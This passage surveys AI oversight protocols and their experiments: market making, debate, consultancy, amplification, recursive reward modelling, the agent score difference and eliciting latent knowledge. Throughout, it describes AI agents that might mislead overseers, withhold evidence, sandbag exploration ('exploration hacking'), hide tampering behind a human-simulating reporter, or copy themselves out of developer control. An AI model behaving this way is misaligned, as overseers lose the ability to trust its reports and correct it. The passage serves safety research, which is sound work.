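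The copy might repeat the false account, and questioning it would then achieve little without a way to inspect it. A sincere mistake would leave no sign of deception, so a later trader would have to refute it in the ordinary way. Another commenter pointed out that an early argument might persuade the overseer not to read any later ones. Exposing the lie would then come too late. The commenter thought debate has the same problem.

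### Would training settle on the truth?

If the market maker always gives the right answer and no argument can shift it, the trader earns nothing. Shah argued that the trader could do better by being unpredictable, because the market maker can't forecast the overseer's final opinion without knowing which arguments the overseer will see.

He illustrated this with coin flips. The overseer wants to know how many coins landed heads but can look at only one at a time, while the market maker and the trader can see them all. Each round, the trader reveals a randomly chosen coin, and the overseer estimates the total by counting the heads seen so far and assuming that half of the remaining coins are heads.

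Suppose that 60 of 100 coins are heads and there are ten rounds. The overseer's estimate starts at 50 and, after ten random coins, averages 51. The market maker's best opening forecast is therefore 51, even though it has access to the correct answer of 60. The first coin then moves the forecast up by 0.36 if it is heads or down by 0.55 if it is tails, so the trader earns a reward either way. With many more coins than rounds and about as many heads as tails, each coin moves the forecast by close to 0.5.

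More rounds would let the overseer see every coin. Shah thought training might still fail, because the trader could sometimes reveal a coin and sometimes say nothing. The market maker would again be unsure what the overseer would see, and the trader would get some reward at each step. He argued that this mixed strategy was better even for a trader that optimized only for its reward at the current step.

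Hubinger replied that such a trader isn't myopic in the sense he needs. His myopic trader takes the market maker as it is and picks the argument that will move the forecast most now. Shah's trader benefits because its habit of withholding coins has already shaped what the market maker learned to predict. Hubinger compared his trader to an agent using causal decision theory, who considers only what an action causes. He compared Shah's to an agent using evidential or updateless decision theory, who can also consider how others have responded to a policy before the agent acts on it. He thought a trader of the second kind could still be deceptive, and agreed that market making would fail with one.

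Shah asked how training would produce the kind of myopia Hubinger wanted. Hubinger suggested starting with a standard reinforcement learning method that rewards each step separately, which at least creates no incentive to look further ahead. He said that guaranteeing myopia would require more constraints, enforced by inspecting the models, and that nobody knew whether these would work. Shah expected the scheme to break at this point. He guessed that training would not converge on the truth even with unlimited data, perfect exploration and a model of unlimited capacity. By contrast, he thought one could prove that debate reaches its equilibrium, because it is a zero-sum game, and that imitative amplification reaches the truth in the coin example. The exchange ended with Shah saying he might write some simple code to test market making on the coins.

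Hubinger's definition doesn't seem to fully answer the objection. Suppose a coin has landed heads and there is one round. The overseer is 100% sure of heads after seeing the coin and 50% sure otherwise. If the trader has always shown the coin so far, the market maker will forecast 100%. Showing the coin now earns the trader nothing, while staying silent leaves the overseer at 50% and earns 0.5. Even a trader that treats the market maker as fixed will therefore prefer silence.

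Once the trader stays silent, the market maker learns to forecast 50%, and the trader again gains by showing the coin. The two incentives balance only if the trader shows the coin half the time and the market maker forecasts 75%. With two rounds, the balanced opening forecast is 87.5%, and with three it is about 94%, because the trader has more chances to reveal the coin. A long exchange can therefore bring the forecast close to the truth in this small case. But training could cycle without reaching this balance, and longer exchanges don't help much if coins still far outnumber rounds.

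### Questions that take a long time to settle

Another commenter asked what a market maker would do with a question that takes the overseer much longer to settle than any question in training. For instance, an educated person in 1690 might have asked whether liberal democracy is a good idea. People have argued about this for centuries and still don't understand some basic issues, such as when it is rational to vote.

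If every training exchange stops after the same number of rounds, the market maker learns to predict what the overseer thinks after that many rounds. On a hard question, that opinion may depend mostly on the overseer's background and temperament. Hubinger would instead continue each exchange until the forecast settles. A commenter suggested discarding training questions whose forecasts take too long to settle, and asked whether the market maker would still learn to predict the settled opinion on harder questions.

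Hubinger said that this depends on how neural networks generalise, which we can't yet predict from theory. He guessed that simply scaling up current methods would produce a deceptive model. If the model instead honestly tried to predict the overseer's opinion after some number of steps, he expected it to average over different lengths of discussion rather than use a fixed cut-off. The commenter worried that people might have to make urgent decisions, such as whether to accept a proposed system of government run by AI, long before their opinions had settled.

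### Paying for information in hindsight

Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2026), in *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets*, reward the trader differently. They start with a seller who knows more than the buyer and can choose which facts to reveal. Suppose the buyer thinks there is a 10% chance that a company will fail. The seller knows that the company's largest customer has left, which would raise the buyer's estimate to 40%. The seller also knows that the company has already replaced some of the lost business, and learning this too would lower the estimate to 20%.

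The buyer's score is the logarithm of the probability they gave to the actual outcome, and they pay for information according to how much it seems to improve this score. If the company fails, revealing only the lost customer improves the score by log(0.4/0.1), or 1.39, while revealing the context as well improves it by log(0.2/0.1), or 0.69. The buyer doesn't yet know whether the company will fail, but the average improvement under their updated belief is 0.31 for the lost customer alone and 0.04 with the context, so the seller still earns more by leaving the context out.

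Market making gives the trader a reason to add the context at the next step, because the trader gets a reward of 0.2 for moving the forecast from 40% to 20%. But the incomplete claim is still rewarded 0.3 unless the market maker predicted the correction. The marginal value mechanism, which Sudhir and Tran-Thanh present as a generalisation of market making, gives no reward until all the information is in.

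It uses many copies of one AI model, all with the same knowledge. Each copy in turn may add information, and the evaluator records what they would decide after each addition. The process stops when the next copy predicts that adding more would earn it no net reward. The evaluator then uses everything they have learned to judge how much each addition improved the decision, subtracts a penalty for the addition, and rewards the copy that made it. For a forecast, the improvement is the amount by which the addition reduced the market maker's loss in Hubinger's procedure.

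| Information added | Change in belief | Value when the evaluator first reads it | Value with both facts known |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lost customer alone | 10% to 40% | 0.31 | −0.05 |
| The context, after the claim | 40% to 20% | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Both together | 10% to 20% | 0.04 | 0.04 |

In hindsight, the incomplete claim made the forecast worse, so the copy that supplied it loses 0.05 and the copy that corrected it gains 0.09. The first copy would gain 0.04 if it revealed both facts itself.

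Sudhir and Tran-Thanh prove a general version of this result for an evaluator who updates beliefs perfectly. At equilibrium, the first copy gives information that no later copy can profitably add to when everyone accounts for possible replies, so the later copies add nothing. If several pieces of information meet this condition, the first copy chooses the one that the evaluator values most on reading it.

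The number of copies must have no fixed limit. The game isn't zero-sum, so a fixed group could collude to earn the largest possible total reward. The possibility that another copy will join and expose them is meant to prevent this.

Even at equilibrium, the best information can stay hidden. In an example from the same paper, an evaluator choosing between two options initially favours the worse one. One fact would reveal the better option, a second appears to refute the first, and a third answers the refutation. The first two are easy to supply, but the third costs 100, while choosing correctly is worth only 1. If the first copy reveals its fact, the second can profitably refute it, and nobody will spend 100 to answer the refutation. The first copy therefore withholds its fact, and the evaluator chooses the worse option.

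Sudhir and Tran-Thanh hope to show that the harm from such cases can never exceed the cost of defending the correct information. They haven't proved this, and the bound would be weak here, since it allows a loss of up to 100 on a decision worth 1. It could still help in comparing protocols, because a protocol that lowered that cost would have a tighter bound.

### Experiments with language models

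Holmes (2024), in *Demonstration of AI Safety via Market Making*, built a small working example with freely downloadable language models and showed that they could play the parts of market maker and trader. Holmes did not implement the training steps and said that the project fell short of testing whether the method works.

Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues (2025) ran a larger experiment in *From Competition to Coordination*, also without training. They told one copy of a model to judge a question, explain its reasoning and give a probability. A second copy wrote an argument intended to move that probability as far as possible. The first copy then reconsidered its judgement with the earlier arguments in view. The exchange ended after ten judgements, or sooner if the last three probabilities were within 0.2 of each other.

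They tested 16 models on five sets of questions about facts, common sense and ethics, and compared the accuracy of each model's first and final judgements. The table shows the average change for each family of models, in percentage points.

| Models | TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | Scruples (everyday dilemmas) | CommonsenseQA 2.0 | ETHICS, common sense | ETHICS, justice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
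| GPT | +2.74 | +1.19 | +0.99 | +1.77 | −1.00 |
| Qwen | +6.08 | +6.05 | +6.67 | +6.05 | +9.99 |
| Llama | +5.00 | +1.14 | +0.89 | +0.66 | −0.86 |

The Qwen models gained the most, especially the medium-sized ones. The 8-billion-parameter model improved by 11 to 18 points on every set, and the 14-billion-parameter model gained 20 points on questions about justice. But accuracy fell in 22 of the 80 combinations of model and question set. The two open-weight GPT models, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, each did worse on four of the five sets, by up to about 3 points. Gho and colleagues suggest that larger models have less room to improve because they start out more accurate, which could explain small gains but not losses.

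It is also hard to credit the trader for the improvement, because the baseline is the model's first answer. The model had at least two more chances to think about the question and might have improved by reconsidering on its own. Gho and colleagues report that market making was up to 8% more accurate than debate, although debate sometimes improved more on its own starting point.

The stopping rule is loose for yes-or-no questions. It counts successive probabilities of 0.45, 0.55 and 0.60 as settled, even though they cross from no to yes, so an exchange can stop while the model is still changing its answer.

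The experiment also left out most of what makes market making an oversight protocol. It had no overseer whose opinion the market maker could predict. The same model played both trader and market maker, so the experiment didn't test the case oversight is meant to handle, where the trader is more capable than the overseer. Neither copy learned from its rewards, so the results can't show whether training would teach a trader to mislead or withhold evidence, or whether the forecasts would settle as Hubinger hoped. Gho and colleagues assumed that both copies would act in good faith, but acknowledged that rewarding the trader for moving the forecast could encourage deceptive arguments.

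## When does each protocol reward the truth?

The market-making experiments, like most of the consultancy and debate experiments, measured how often a model ended up with the right answer. For training, a more useful measure is the agent score difference, which is the extra reward an agent gets for defending the true answer.

### The agent score difference

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues calculate this figure from two separate runs of a protocol. In one run the agent argues for the true answer, and p(true) is the probability the judge then gives to that answer. In the other run the agent argues for the false answer, and p(false) is the probability the judge then gives to the false one. The agent score difference is

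log p(true) − log p(false).

Suppose an agent's reward is the natural logarithm of the probability the judge assigns to its answer. If arguing for the true answer would bring that probability to 0.8, and arguing for the false one would bring it to 0.6, the agent gets about 0.29 more reward by telling the truth. If the two probabilities were swapped, it would get about 0.29 less, and training would push it towards lying.

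The probabilities add up to 1.4, which is possible because they come from different conversations. After hearing the truthful agent, the judge gives the false answer a probability of 0.2. A liar would earn more than 0.2 because it would have argued for the false answer.

In a debate where two identical agents speak at the same time, the judge reads the same arguments whichever agent is being scored, so the agent score difference measures the same thing as the judge's own score. Under other protocols, the judge's accuracy can be a poor measure of how much the agent gains from honesty.

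Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues show this with an imaginary protocol called OpenTrust, in which the agent picks an answer and the judge always believes it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered over 90% of school mathematics problems correctly, so an OpenTrust judge would look very accurate. Yet the agent score difference is log 1 − log 1 = 0, because the agent would score just as well by lying.

The judge's accuracy can also hide an incentive to tell the truth. In the 0.8 and 0.6 example, the judge sides with the agent in both runs, so if a coin toss decides which answer the agent defends, the judge is right only half the time. The agent still earns more for defending the true answer if its reward depends on the judge's probability, but not if it gets one point for winning, the simpler measure applied earlier to the consultancy experiments.

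### A test on school mathematics

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues tested several protocols on 100 grade-school problems, each with a right answer and a plausible wrong one. The judge was a small model, GPT-4o-mini. The agents were Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku, each with and without a calculator, and DeepSeek-V3 without one.

Logarithmic scores give an infinite penalty when a probability is zero, so the reported results use Brier scores, which measure squared error. With the reported formula, the agent score difference is 2 × (p(true) − p(false)), which ranges from −2 to 2.

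| Protocol | Agent score difference | Gap between p(true) and p(false) |
|---|---|---|
| Debate, four versions | 1.37 to 1.42 | 68 to 71 points |
| Judge hears no one | 1.24 | 62 points |
| Judge reads one argument and asks nothing | 1.23 | 61 points |
| Consultancy, four versions | 0.28 to 0.37 | 14 to 18 points |

When the judge hears no arguments, the agent earns reward for agreeing with what the judge already thinks. This rule rewarded true answers well because the problems were easy. The judge alone gave the right answer a probability of about 81% on average, and simultaneous debate raised that to about 85%.

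Consultancy removed most of the reward for truth. A judge who read one argument without asking questions did much better, and Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues conclude from this that questioning the agent made the judge easier to manipulate. But the prompts also differed. The consultants' prompt made convincing the judge their sole goal, while the prompt for agents who wrote single arguments told them to expect an opponent they didn't have, which might have made these agents lie more cautiously.

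The calculator probably mattered less than the design suggests. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the wrong answers and was instructed to prefer reasoning errors over arithmetic errors, and a calculator doesn't help much with finding reasoning errors.

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues describe the experiment as small and demonstrative. It had one judge, and no agent learned to lie. Prompts told each agent which answer to defend, so the results are informative only if lying on instruction resembles the lying that training might produce. The scores are averages, and Sudhir and colleagues suggest measuring the worst cases too, because a single piece of vulnerable code could be enough for an AI system to copy itself out of its developer's control.

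### Protocols the benchmark left out

The benchmark did not cover amplification, recursive reward modelling or market making. The definition still applies to them, but the figures below are inferred from each protocol's rules using invented probabilities, not measured.

An imitating model earns reward only for matching the amplified overseer's answer. It is like an agent whose judge decides without hearing from anyone, except that the overseer has help. Suppose the amplified overseer adds the eight numbers correctly 93% of the time, getting 41, and otherwise always gets 43. The advantage of answering 41 over 43 is then log(0.93/0.07), or about 2.6.

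The advantage depends entirely on the amplified overseer being right. A comment under *AI safety via market making* describes an overseer who answers "what is 100 + 100?" by asking the model for 2 × 100, and answers "what is 2 × 100?" by asking it for 100 + 100. A model that replies 150 to both questions matches the amplified overseer, so training would penalise a change to 200. In a debate, an opponent could point out circular reasoning this short.

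Recursive reward modelling rewards approval from an overseer who has a helper. Suppose the overseer is 90% confident in an answer when the helper finds no fault and 10% confident when it reports one. If the helper reports faults in a share c of false answers and a share f of true ones, the agent score difference is

(c − f) × log 9.

A helper that checks a random half of the list and never invents mistakes has c = ½ and f = 0, which makes the difference about 1.1. If it also invents a mistake in a third of the true answers, the difference falls to about 0.37. If it invents mistakes as often as it finds real ones, there is no extra reward for honesty.

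One experiment gives some idea of what these shares depend on. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had a strong model solve programming problems and visual puzzles, then defend its solution to a weaker judge. This setup, open consultancy, made judges more likely to accept the solution whether it was right or wrong. In three of five model pairings, adding a critic made judges accept wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often, while they rejected right ones about as often as before.

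The critic made no difference in the other two pairings, where it was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and judges often repeated its claims without checking them. Elasky and colleagues did not train a model on these verdicts, and five pairings are too few to establish a rule. But a helper that knows no more than the overseer gives the overseer no new reason to reward the truth.

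In market making, the trader earns reward for moving the forecast in either direction, so its incentive to tell the truth depends on the current forecast. In the earlier addition example, the correct argument that raised the forecast from 30% to 98% earned 0.68. A misleading argument that lowered it to 10% would have earned 0.20, which is 0.48 less. Once the forecast is at 98%, another correct argument can earn at most 0.02, while a misleading one that lowers the forecast to 40% earns 0.58, at least 0.56 more.

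Gho and colleagues describe market making as traders buying and selling claims according to their beliefs, until the price reflects their collective opinion. Someone who backs a falsehood in such a market loses money when the truth comes out, but Hubinger's trader holds no shares and loses nothing when a later argument corrects it.

The market maker's reward matters more, because people will use its answers. Let p* be the overseer's final probability for the true answer. A market maker that assigns 90% probability to the true answer scores (2p* − 1) × log 9 more than one that assigns 90% to the false answer. This difference is positive only if the overseer ends up favouring the true answer (p* > 1/2), however good the market maker's own information is.

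### From reward to truthful agents

A protocol that rewards the truth on the questions people test will not necessarily produce a truthful agent. The argument that it will has four premises:

1. The agent knows the true answer or can work it out.
2. Under this protocol, the true answer can be made more convincing to this overseer than a false one.
3. Training finds the policy that earns the most reward.
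4. The truth keeps its advantage as agents become more capable.

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) works through a similar argument for an AI agent that does research in an isolated data centre. A safety case is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues don't think anyone can yet make a strong case of this kind, and their sketch is most useful for showing what is missing.

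Open consultancy depends most on the agent knowing the truth, since nobody else contributes information. In recursive reward modelling, a helper may catch an honest mistake. In iterated amplification, the imitating model need not know the answer at first, but the overseer and the copies of the model must be able to find it together. In market making, a trader has to find the arguments that would settle the overseer's opinion.

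An agent can know the truth and still be unable to defend it. Debate researchers worry about obfuscated arguments, which contain a flaw that neither debater can find with the available computing power. A dishonest debater can use one to force a draw. In a newer version, prover-estimator debate, one agent breaks its case into smaller claims and the other gives each a probability. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) explains that honest debaters can then win with about as much computation as dishonest ones, provided that small changes in the probabilities don't change the outcome. It also warns that honest debaters could still reveal information they shouldn't through what they say.

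These proofs don't apply to a person questioning a consultant. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* points out that the formal guarantees for debate and some single-agent protocols assume that an efficient algorithm does the checking and needs only a few human judgements.

Some truths may also be hard to argue for. Buhl and colleagues give the example of research taste, which people acquire from many cases and may not be able to justify step by step. A false argument, meanwhile, can look sound to a judge who sees only one part of it if a word changes meaning between parts. Amplification and recursive reward modelling seem vulnerable to the same problem, because they also divide questions among people or models that each see only a part.

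The overseer doesn't have to be right every time. Buhl and colleagues expect random errors to cancel out over training, but an agent can learn to exploit a consistent bias. Training a model to imitate the amplified answer avoids the biases that an agent's persuasion would exploit, but the model still learns any bias in that answer.

The claim that training finds the best-rewarded policy matters most where the agent has to discover good behaviour by trial and error, as in consultancy, debate and recursive reward modelling. An agent might avoid trying certain arguments so that training never reinforces them. Researchers call this exploration hacking. Buhl and colleagues want evidence that the agent isn't passing up substantial rewards in this way. One of their ideas is to keep training one debater while the other stays fixed. If the fixed debater's reward hardly falls, it probably wasn't holding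 back. They say nobody yet knows how to get a robust guarantee.

Imitation relies less on exploration because the amplified overseer supplies an answer to copy. Market making also requires the trader and the market maker to settle into a stable pattern, and the coin-flip objection is a reason to doubt that they would. More thorough exploration isn't always better, because when the judge can be fooled, it helps the agent find lies the judge will believe.

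There is little evidence that the truth keeps its advantage as agents get stronger. In the school mathematics experiment, debaters who were better at persuading the judge also had larger agent score differences, and consultants showed no clear trend. But the steepest rise came when the judge read just one argument, which was the stand-in for plain RLHF. A trend fitted to five versions of three models can't show that debate favours the truth more as agents get stronger, or that RLHF gains most from more capable agents.

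### What the overseer would conclude

Even if all four premises hold for the questions used in training, the overseer's considered opinion may still differ from the truth on other questions. Amplification is meant to produce the answer a person would give with a great deal of help, and market making is meant to produce the opinion a person would hold after hearing every argument. Either is likely to be better than a first impression. But Hubinger acknowledges in *AI safety via market making* that market making could settle on an answer for which the false arguments are more convincing than the true ones. Hearing every argument also doesn't help with a fact that none of them mentions.

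*Answering questions honestly given world model mismatches* expresses an ideal person's answer as a formula:

HumanAnswer(q, ω) = Answer(q, P(s | O(s) = ω)).

Here q is the question, ω is what the person has observed, s is a possible course of events, and O(s) is what the person would observe if s happened. The person works out how likely each s is given ω, then uses those probabilities to answer q. Even someone who reasons perfectly will be wrong if their observations point to the wrong events.

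### Predicting a person or reporting what the model knows

Paul Christiano worries that a model trained on human answers may learn to predict those answers instead of reporting what it knows. *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization* gives the example of an AI system that buys a company's stock because it expects a merger. Its owner wants it to mention the merger when asked. Developers can train it on questions whose answers people know and hope it will be equally honest about the rest. But it could do just as well in training by predicting what a person would say, and it would then leave out the merger whenever a person wouldn't have known about it.

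*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) explains the problem using an imaginary vault where an AI system protects a diamond. The system chooses actions that it predicts will lead to good-looking camera footage. Some of those actions might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera. To predict the footage correctly, the system has to take the tampering into account, so in some sense it knows that the diamond is gone.

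Developers then train a second part of the system, the reporter, to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there, using cases simple enough for people to judge. Christiano, Cotra and Xu describe two possible reporters. The direct translator answers from the system's own information, while the human simulator gives the answer a person would believe after seeing the footage. Both give the same answers in every training case, so they earn the same reward. Their answers differ only when the system tampers in a way that people can't detect.

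The agent score difference doesn't distinguish between these reporters, because it compares the rewards for true and false answers, not how a model arrives at them. Even if the truth earned more on every training question, both reporters would receive the full reward. If people make predictable mistakes in the training data, the human simulator earns more because it copies them. The simulator may also be easier to learn if the system already predicts human behaviour for other purposes.

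This worry applies directly to two of the protocols. An imitating model must predict an amplified person's answer, and a market maker must predict a person's final opinion, so a perfect human simulator would fully meet either training objective. A consultant, or an agent in recursive reward modelling, would instead predict what the overseer will approve.

Better-informed overseers would catch more tampering. In one approach, a person operates the vault, tries to fool an observer, and then supplies the correct answers. The bugs planted in CriticGPT's training served a similar purpose. This approach rewards a reporter for knowing more than the observer, but it doesn't reward knowledge that the operator lacks. A reporter could do well by simulating a very thorough person who checks for every trick the operator might have thought of.

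Debate, amplification and recursive reward modelling could extend what the operator understands. Christiano, Cotra and Xu assume, for the sake of argument, that these methods produce assistants that investigate questions and report their findings honestly. They think the problem could remain, because training a model to use some knowledge may take fewer resources than training an assistant to explain it. For example, a model that predicts how proteins fold may take much less compute to train than one that can also explain why a given protein folds as it does. If the vault's system uses knowledge that even the assisted people lack, a reporter that simulates those people will miss the tampering.

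This failure is possible but not necessarily common. Christiano, Cotra and Xu reject a method if they can describe any plausible case in which it fails, because they want methods that still work for systems far more capable than people. From conversations with machine learning researchers, Christiano has the impression that many of the optimists expect sufficiently capable models to generalise towards honest reporting. The two reporters agree on the training data, so training results alone can't show whether the optimists are right.

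Researchers have therefore looked for ways to make training favour the honest reporter. *Teaching ML to answer questions honestly* proposes changing the learning process so that predicting human answers is no longer easier to learn than answering honestly. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses another proposal, which is to reward reporters whose answers vary more with the system's internal state. An honest reporter's answers should change when the system has detected tampering, even if the footage looks the same. But a dishonest reporter could use the internal state as a source of random numbers to choose among stories that fit the footage, and its answers would vary just as much.

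## What the overseer can see and check

An overseer's final beliefs depend on what it has seen, which other parties usually help to choose. The protocols differ in how they divide this choice between the overseer and the other parties.

| Protocol | What the overseer sees | Who selects it |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | One case for one answer, and replies to questions | The consultant, prompted by the judge's questions |
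| Debate | A case for each answer | Two opponents, each of whom can show what the other left out |
| Iterated amplification | Answers to sub-questions | The overseer chooses the questions and copies of the model choose the answers |
| Recursive reward modelling | The agent's work and the helpers' findings | The overseer chooses what helpers examine and the helpers choose what to report |
| Market making | Every argument the traders wrote | The traders, who look for whatever will move the forecast |

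An amplified overseer has the most control over the questions but can miss anything it doesn't think to ask about. Suppose it is comparing two transport plans, one with a route that floods every winter, and never asks about flooding. The copies won't mention it because they only answer the questions they receive. A consultant defending that route has a reason to steer the judge away from the subject. In recursive reward modelling, a helper will probably report the flooding if the overseer has asked it to look for risks. In market making, a trader is rewarded for raising the subject if it would change the forecast, but the overseer also has to read any misleading arguments that changed the forecast.

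### Evidence, reasoning and verdicts

An overseer may see evidence, reasoning or only a verdict. In the addition example, the eight numbers are evidence, because the overseer can look at them no matter who points them out. The seven additions are reasoning, which the overseer can test one step at a time. "The total is 41" is a verdict, and so is a helper's report that it found no mistakes.

Amplification mostly gives the overseer verdicts, such as the subtotals 20 and 21, while a helper in recursive reward modelling can also point out a bad step. Adding a verdict to the evidence can make the overseer's judgement worse, as it did for the fact-checkers who followed an AI rater's reasoning and repeated its mistakes.

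The reasoning a model writes for an overseer may also differ from the process that produced its answer. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* notes that the written reasoning can leave out factors that biased the answer. An overseer can still check the argument, since 9 + 6 = 15 is true however the model reached its total. The paper calls this "verifiability without transparency".

### Hidden articles and visible problems

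Many debate experiments hid a story from the judge, so they couldn't show whether debate improved the judge's reasoning or just helped it find the right passage. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2024) addressed this by using nine sets of two-choice questions. In three sets, the judge couldn't see the article the question was about. In the other six, which included mathematics, logic, science and questions about images, the judge saw everything the consultant or debaters saw. Gemini 1.5 Pro was the consultant or debater, and the judges were the same model and three weaker ones. Current models are far more capable than these, so the pattern of results is more useful than the exact scores.

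Debate beat assigned consultancy on every type of task. When the article was hidden, debate also passed a harder test, because every judge except the weakest did better with it than with no help. But all the judges, even the weak ones, did best when they could read the whole article instead of relying on the parts that the debaters selected.

On text questions where nothing was hidden from the judge, debate gave GPT-3.5 a small advantage over answering alone and gave Gemini 1.0 Pro no clear advantage. It made the weakest judge, Gemma 7B, less accurate. It also made Gemini 1.5 Pro less accurate, but that judge was as capable as the debaters and needed no oversight protocol.

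Judges also did no better with three rounds of argument than with one. Asking them to reason step by step before deciding either made no difference or lowered their accuracy. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues suspect that weaker judges then relied on their own reasoning and ignored better arguments from the debaters.

They also examined open consultancy, using only the assigned consultations in which the consultant happened to defend the answer it gave when asked directly. That answer was right for 88% of the questions with a hidden article, 84% of the text questions with nothing hidden and 71% of the image questions.

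In open consultancy, judges found the consultant about equally convincing whether the answer it chose was right or wrong, so they were very accurate when it was right and inaccurate when it was wrong. In open debate, one model defends the answer it chose and an opponent has to defend the other. Judges did slightly worse in open debate than in open consultancy when the first model was right, but much better when it was wrong.

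As with the imaginary OpenTrust judge, overall accuracy does not show this difference. On the questions with a hidden article, open consultancy even had the higher overall accuracy. The errors matter more in training, where each wrong answer the judge accepts earns a reward.

These results are a reason to worry about open consultancy with weak judges, but they don't directly test Fabien Roger's proposal, because his consultant chooses its answer with the judge's reaction in mind and these consultants did not. The results also don't show how well a consultant would have done by defending the right answer to the same question. The questions the consultant got wrong were probably harder than average, so judges may have found them harder too.

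### A critic who knows more than the judge

Elasky and colleagues compared open consultancy with and without a critic on 976 programming problems and 120 visual puzzles from the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark. The judge could see both the problem and the proposed solution. The critic was a second copy of the model that had written the solution. Unlike an opponent in an ordinary debate, it was free to agree with the solution.

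The judge then ruled the solution right or wrong. Elasky and colleagues scored these rulings with macro-F1, a measure that counts both missed cases and false alarms and gives equal weight to right and wrong solutions. A judge who approves everything scores poorly even if most solutions are right. The table shows how much the critic added to the score under open consultancy, and how often judges who reached the right verdict had done their own checking.

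| Solver and critic | Judge | Task | Change in score with a critic | Judge checked, without critic | Judge checked, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 points | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 points | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 points | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 points | 82% | 31% |
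| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 points | 67% | 53% |

The last two changes are small enough to be due to chance. In the three successful pairings, the critic could give the judge a specific reason to reject a wrong solution, such as an input that makes the program fail.

Claude Opus 4.5, by contrast, rejected too many right answers when it saw only the solution. Adding the critic's assessment made it 33 percentage points more likely to accept a right solution and about 9 points more likely to accept a wrong one. A critic can therefore correct a judge that rejects too many solutions as well as one that accepts too many.

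Elasky and colleagues conclude that a critic helps only if it is better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checks what it says. The strong model was better at checking solutions than at producing them in all five pairings, including the two where the critic didn't help, so that advantage isn't enough to make a critic useful.

The checking rates in the table come from samples of 51 to 89 transcripts and cover only correct verdicts. In the two unsuccessful pairings, judges checked less with a critic than without one.

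Both conditions failed in the same two pairings, so the experiment can't show whether meeting just one would be enough. In the successful pairings, the judges scored within 3 points of the critic. A judge who simply copied the critic would have matched its score. The transcripts suggest these judges did more than copy, but their checking did not make them much better than the critic.

Almost all the benefit came from the critic's first assessment. Removing the later speeches changed 1% to 6% of verdicts in the successful pairings and had no measurable effect on the score. Adding a second consultant that defended its own solution, instead of a critic, made no clear difference in the larger Qwen pairing and lowered the score by 5.6 points in the smaller one. For a single judgement, a solution and one independent critique may be enough, although longer exchanges could still be useful in training.

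The gain from a critic also depends on the judge's instructions. The original prompt told judges to distrust the solver's defence and construct their own test. When Elasky and colleagues removed this advice for Qwen3.5-35B, its score without a critic rose from 69 to 77 and its score with a critic hardly changed, so the critic's advantage fell from 14.0 points to 7.3. Under the original prompt, the judge had sometimes invented counterexamples with arithmetic mistakes and used them to overrule a solver and critic that were both right.

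Making the judge as capable as the critic reduced the advantage further, to 3.3 points with the original prompt and 1.9 with the simpler one. The 1.9-point advantage could be due to chance. This fits the idea that critics help most where the judge is weakest, provided the judge can still check them.

A critic can also approve an answer without checking the part that matters. In a pilot debate about sharing candies among 25 students, the solver's answer of 300 differed from the official one. The critic confirmed the arithmetic but did not question how the solver had interpreted the problem.

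Any measurement of whether an overseer can recognise the truth depends on someone else having got the answers right, and sometimes the official answer is wrong. In earlier work with the programming benchmark BigCodeBench, Elasky and colleagues found that faulty tests had made debate look much worse than it was. One task was to produce a series covering 1 to 10 January inclusive, but its test required nine entries instead of ten. Both debaters wrote programs that gave ten, and the judge agreed, but the programs failed the test. An automated review flagged at least one problem in 57% of the 1,140 tasks.

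A judge who can't follow a dispute may be more accurate when given an agreed answer than when given more arguments. When Jiang and colleagues had two consultants settle their disagreement before reporting to the judge, the weakest judges were about 6 points more accurate than after a debate. Stronger judges were about 3 or 4 points less accurate, perhaps because they could learn from the disagreement. But the consultants reported high confidence even when they kept or adopted a wrong answer, so their confidence did little to help a weak judge spot errors.

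### What the model's answer does to people

Human overseers may also defer to a model when they should be checking it. Recchia and colleagues tested this in two studies, telling participants that the model was usually but not always right.

In the first study, 192 people each answered four two-choice questions. The questions covered contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Participants gave an initial estimate, questioned a 2023 version of GPT-3.5, and then gave a final answer. The model had answered three of each person's four questions correctly when the researchers asked it directly.

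Participants' accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but they would have reached 75% by accepting the model's original answer every time. The reported totals imply that they answered correctly about 82% of the time when the model was right and 38% when it was wrong. They corrected some of the model's errors but rejected a larger number of its correct answers.

Half the participants first read arguments the model had written for both answers. This group did better on questions where the model's original answer was wrong. However, Recchia and colleagues had not planned that comparison in advance, and the arguments made no significant difference to accuracy across all questions. Reading both sides also made people trust the model less, which made their probability estimates worse because the model was usually right.

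Participants reached the right answer 72 times when the model's original answer was wrong. In 20 of these cases, the model switched to arguing for the right answer during the conversation. In another 40, participants noticed the model contradicting itself, pieced the answer together from its replies, or both. They would have had much less evidence of the right answer if the model had lied consistently.

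In the second study, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions and could search the internet for about 20 minutes per question. They first saw GPT-4's reasoning and its answer, which was right 75% of the time. Half of them also received a list of research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. The freelancers' accuracy was 73% with the list and 74% without it. Experts thought only about 40% of the suggested questions were likely to be useful.

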